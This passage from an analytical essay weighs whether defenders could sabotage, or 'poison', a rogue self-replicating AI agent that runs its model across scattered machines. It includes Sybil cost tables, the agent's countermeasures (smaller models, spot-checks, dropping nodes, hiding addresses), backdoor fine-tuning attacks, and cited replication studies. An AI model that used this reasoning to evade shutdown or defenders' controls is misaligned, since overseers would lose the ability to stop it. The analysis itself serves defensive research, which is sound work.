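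An agent's prompts would probably contain its instructions, its recent actions and the output of its commands, so defenders who read them could learn what the agent was doing and which systems it had reached. They might miss some of the most useful details, though. Only 66% of names and other key terms were recovered in full at the last of the four nodes, and passwords or network addresses could be even harder to recover, since a language model can't guess random characters from context. If the agent's weights were secret, defenders would also need its developer's help.

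Reading has one large advantage over poisoning, because recomputing a node's results can't reveal that it is reading prompts. But the node would probably have to reconstruct the prompts afterwards, because 2,000 rounds of adjustment take much longer than passing on an activation.

### How an agent could avoid the problem

Qu and colleagues advise people who worry about spying to share a model only with participants they trust. An agent could likewise choose its own machines, or use a model small enough to fit on one of them.

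A rogue agent may not lose much by using a smaller model. In tests by Air and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model replicated in 33% of attempts, while an older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters replicated in 6% to 19%. Anthropic got a 9-billion-parameter model running on eight of the nine types of hardware it tried, Financial Express reports. Larger models don't always need a network of scattered machines either. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The server's owner could still tamper with the model, but could also turn the server off.

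So poisoning would work best against an agent that had gathered many small machines and no large one, which may be uncommon. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that sceptics think models are too large to move around efficiently and that a rogue agent would struggle to find enough computing power. Poisoning requires the agent to be short of hardware. If the sceptics are right, it would be, but it might also be too weak to justify the effort. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of Anthropic's tests that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis.

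An agent that did need a scattered network could use the same checks as any other client. Baser and colleagues designed their sampling check partly to catch compromised serving nodes, and a defender's node would be one from the agent's point of view. For attacks during training, Dolatabadi and colleagues report that their system scored above 90% on a measure that combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flagged nodes that were attackers. The system relies on trusted machines between the stages, so an agent with too few of them might not be able to copy it.

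The agent would also be freer than a commercial network to act on suspicion. If it runs on hijacked computers, it can drop a node on weak evidence and lose only that node's computing power.

Whether these checks would protect the agent depends on how much harm defenders can do with errors too small for the checks to catch. The results in *The Blind Spots of Detection* favour the defenders, but they were obtained with existing checks, and an agent under attack could tighten its tolerance and accept more false alarms.

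### Three ways in

Defenders could try to reach the agent through an open network, through hardware it rents, or through decoy or seized machines. The route they choose affects how many nodes they can run and who else is harmed.

On an open network, defenders could add nodes quickly without breaking into anything. But the agent would be one user among many, and a node in the middle of a chain receives numbers that aren't labeled by user. An agent may also find few such networks worth using. Petals seems dormant, and an agent could compress the 14-billion-parameter model that SwarmLLM has served and run it on a single gaming graphics card instead.

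If an agent runs on rented hardware, the defender is the company that owns the machine. Aguirre suggests that an agent might pay a cloud provider for computing, or run on an account whose owner doesn't know it is there. A provider that noticed the agent could falsify its results, though sealed hardware would make this harder. The provider could also end the rental or record the agent's activity, and it seems to have little reason to prefer poisoning unless it wanted the agent to stay on the machine while investigators traced its other machines.

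A decoy is a computer that defenders leave open to attack in the hope that the agent will break in. A seized machine is one that police or the owner have recovered after the agent took it over. Decoys and seized machines give the closest contact with the agent and involve no other users of a shared service, but they are the hardest to supply in large numbers. According to The Decoder, a real rogue agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough GPUs. A convincing decoy therefore needs an expensive GPU, and defenders can't make the agent choose it. Altering a program on a seized machine would raise the same legal questions that came up with botnets, unless the owner agreed.

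### How many identities poisoning would take

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 calls a day and defenders want to spoil 10% of them, or 10,000. If the agent spot-checks 2% of each node's results and drops any node that fails, each identity spoils about 50 results before the agent drops it. Defenders then need

10,000 / 50 = 200 new identities a day

That is 73,000 a year. The number falls if a failed check doesn't always lead the agent to the guilty node. Writing *q* for the share of results checked and *a* for the chance that a failed check names the right node,

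new identities per day = 10,000 × *q* × *a*

The table also shows how much computing the agent uses for checks, assuming that each check takes a quarter as much as generating the result.

| Results checked | Extra computing for the agent | New identities a day if every failed check names the node | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 200 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5,000 | 500 |

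If the agent can identify the node that sabotaged its work, it easily beats the defenders. Using another 2% of its computing for checks makes their task five times as large.

If the agent can never identify which node is hostile, defenders don't need to replace their nodes. In a network with 2,100 nodes and 21-node chains, 11 hostile nodes would appear in about 10% of chains and could stay in the network indefinitely. The agent couldn't solve this by dropping every node in a chain that failed a check. If it checked 2% of calls and the hostile nodes spoiled 10,000 calls a day, about 200 chains would fail each day. Dropping all 21 nodes from each would remove up to 4,200 nodes a day, twice as many as the network has.

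The agent's best response would be to rerun individual stages on the inputs each had received, if it had enough storage to keep the traffic between stages.

On an open network, one GPU could supply many Sybil identities, so defenders might be able to afford 200 a day. But if each new node had to complete, say, 1,000 stage computations correctly before the agent relied on it, the defenders would end up helping the agent. Their 200 new nodes would do 200,000 computations a day, almost a tenth of the 2.1 million that the agent's 100,000 calls require.

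With decoys, by contrast, defenders would have to get the agent to break into 200 new machines every day. High rates of poisoning seem realistic only on open networks, where honest users are most exposed to it.

### What a poisoned agent might do

A language model in an agent acts by writing commands, which a separate program carries out. The result of each command goes into the model's next prompt. If corruption turned the model's output into nonsense, the program would usually reject it. The agent might then try again, give up, or switch to a smaller model on a machine it trusted.

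Milder corruption could be more dangerous, because a slightly damaged model may still write valid commands but name the wrong file or send data to the wrong address. The agent might be using stolen passwords to operate computers that belong to a hospital or a bank. If defenders spoiled 10,000 calls a day and 1 in 1,000 led to a command that damaged someone's system, that would be ten damaging commands a day. Some of those calls might have led to damage anyway, since a rogue agent's correct commands can also be harmful.

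Software can cause widespread harm by accident. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, according to Gulf News. An agent that malfunctioned while controlling thousands of machines could presumably cause similar failures.

Nobody seems to have measured how often corrupted activations lead to harmful commands. The rate probably depends on the type of corruption, which leaves defenders with a trade-off. Large errors are more likely to stop the agent safely, but the agent can detect and trace them more easily. Small errors last longer but leave the agent running in a damaged state.

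Corruption can also last beyond one session if the agent uses its network to train its model. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training (2026)* studies fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, on a chain of nodes. The attacker controls one middle stage and never sees the text, but tries to train the model to answer unsafe prompts when a hidden trigger is present. Defenders might hope to use the same access to make an agent's model safer or less capable, but the paper's attack aims to make a model less safe, and a mistake by defenders could remove whatever restraints the agent's model still had.

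### Honest users of the same network

Suppose the agent's 100,000 daily calls go through an open network that handles a million a day. If defenders can't tell which calls are the agent's, they have to spoil 10% of all calls to spoil 10% of the agent's. They would spoil 10,000 of the agent's calls and 90,000 from other people, some of whom may be asking about a medicine or a contract.

Defenders could try to target the agent by reading the prompts first. If they recognised all of its calls and misidentified only 1% of other users' calls, they would spoil 900 of those users' calls a day instead of 90,000. But they would have to read 90,000 prompts from strangers every day. Reconstructing a prompt is also slow, so defenders would probably recognise one of the agent's sessions only after it had begun and could falsify only the later calls in it.

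Many users would leave a network if they learned that a government or company was falsifying its results. Stage-by-stage checks or cryptographic proofs would help protect all users, including a rogue agent, from such sabotage. If the network has operators, they could try to exclude the agent by requiring users to identify themselves, though an agent with stolen accounts might pass, and if it has none, nobody has the authority to exclude the agent.

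### Finding the machines instead

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which people with relevant experience played senior US national security officials during a massive cyberattack. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants asked for a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither the plan nor the capability. They also noted that the government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing.

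A node inside the agent's network could supply some of that information without falsifying anything. In the earlier example of a 2,100-node network, with 100 nodes at each of 21 stages, each node handles about 1,000 of the 100,000 calls made each day. If nodes send activations directly to one another, a node in the middle of the chain will exchange data with each of the 100 nodes at the stage before it and the 100 at the stage after it about ten times a day. One node could therefore list 200 machines in a day. Shutting down all 100 at either neighbouring stage would break every chain until the agent loaded those layers somewhere else.

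This compares well with supplying 200 new saboteurs a day, and the two approaches conflict, because a node that falsifies results risks being removed from the network, and it could then no longer observe. The agent could also limit what a node observes by routing traffic through intermediate machines that hide the addresses. If every activation passed through the client, as in the basic Petals design, the node would see only the client. Finding the client might be more valuable than finding other nodes, however, since the client is the program that controls how the model's output is used.

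Shutting machines down is also slow when they are in many countries. The Decoder reports that Air and colleagues' agent crossed borders as easily as it moved within a region, which would force defenders to work with several legal systems at once. In the researchers' simulation, the agent made 13,000 copies of itself in twelve hours, but this assumed an unlimited supply of vulnerable targets, and they call the result an upper limit. Geo News reports that Anthropic also warned that a self-replicating model would have "no centralized point to shut off". An agent would survive the loss of any one stage or server if each of its copies ran on a single machine.

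Poisoning might still help where defenders can see a machine's traffic but can't get anyone to switch the machine off. It might also slow the agent's recovery if defenders use it for a few hours before a coordinated shutdown. Vermeer recommends combining several measures because the AI may find a way round any one of them. The botnet operations support using poisoning as one of several measures more than relying on it alone, since false entries disrupted Storm only while researchers kept sending them.

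### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test most of these claims on an isolated network with simulated outside services. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already works this way. It tests separate skills that an agent would need to replicate itself, including setting up a system to control a network of machines, but it doesn't test the complete process.

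One experiment would give an agent a collection of small GPUs and let it either split a large model among them or run a smaller model on each. If the smaller model completed as many tasks as the large one, a real agent would have little reason to split its model, and defenders would have little to poison. Researchers should repeat the experiment with new models, because small ones are improving quickly.

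A second experiment would replace some nodes with saboteurs, perhaps 0.5%, 2% and 10% of them, and let the agent use whatever checks it had the computing power to run. The researchers would record the tasks it completed, the computing it used for checks, the nodes it dropped by mistake and the harmful commands it gave. They would then run the same tasks after removing the same number of nodes instead. Estimating the rate of harmful commands would require a large sample, since even if none appeared in 3,000 spoiled calls, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

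Qu and colleagues' method also needs testing on the kind of prompts an agent would send, which contain long logs, computer code and random strings. This would show how well defenders could recognise the agent's calls on a shared network and how often they would mistake other people's calls for the agent's.

Poisoning would be worth developing if it made the agent complete far fewer tasks than removing the same nodes did, without making it issue more harmful commands. If poisoning only made the agent's behaviour less predictable, defenders would do better to run their nodes correctly and use them to find the other machines.
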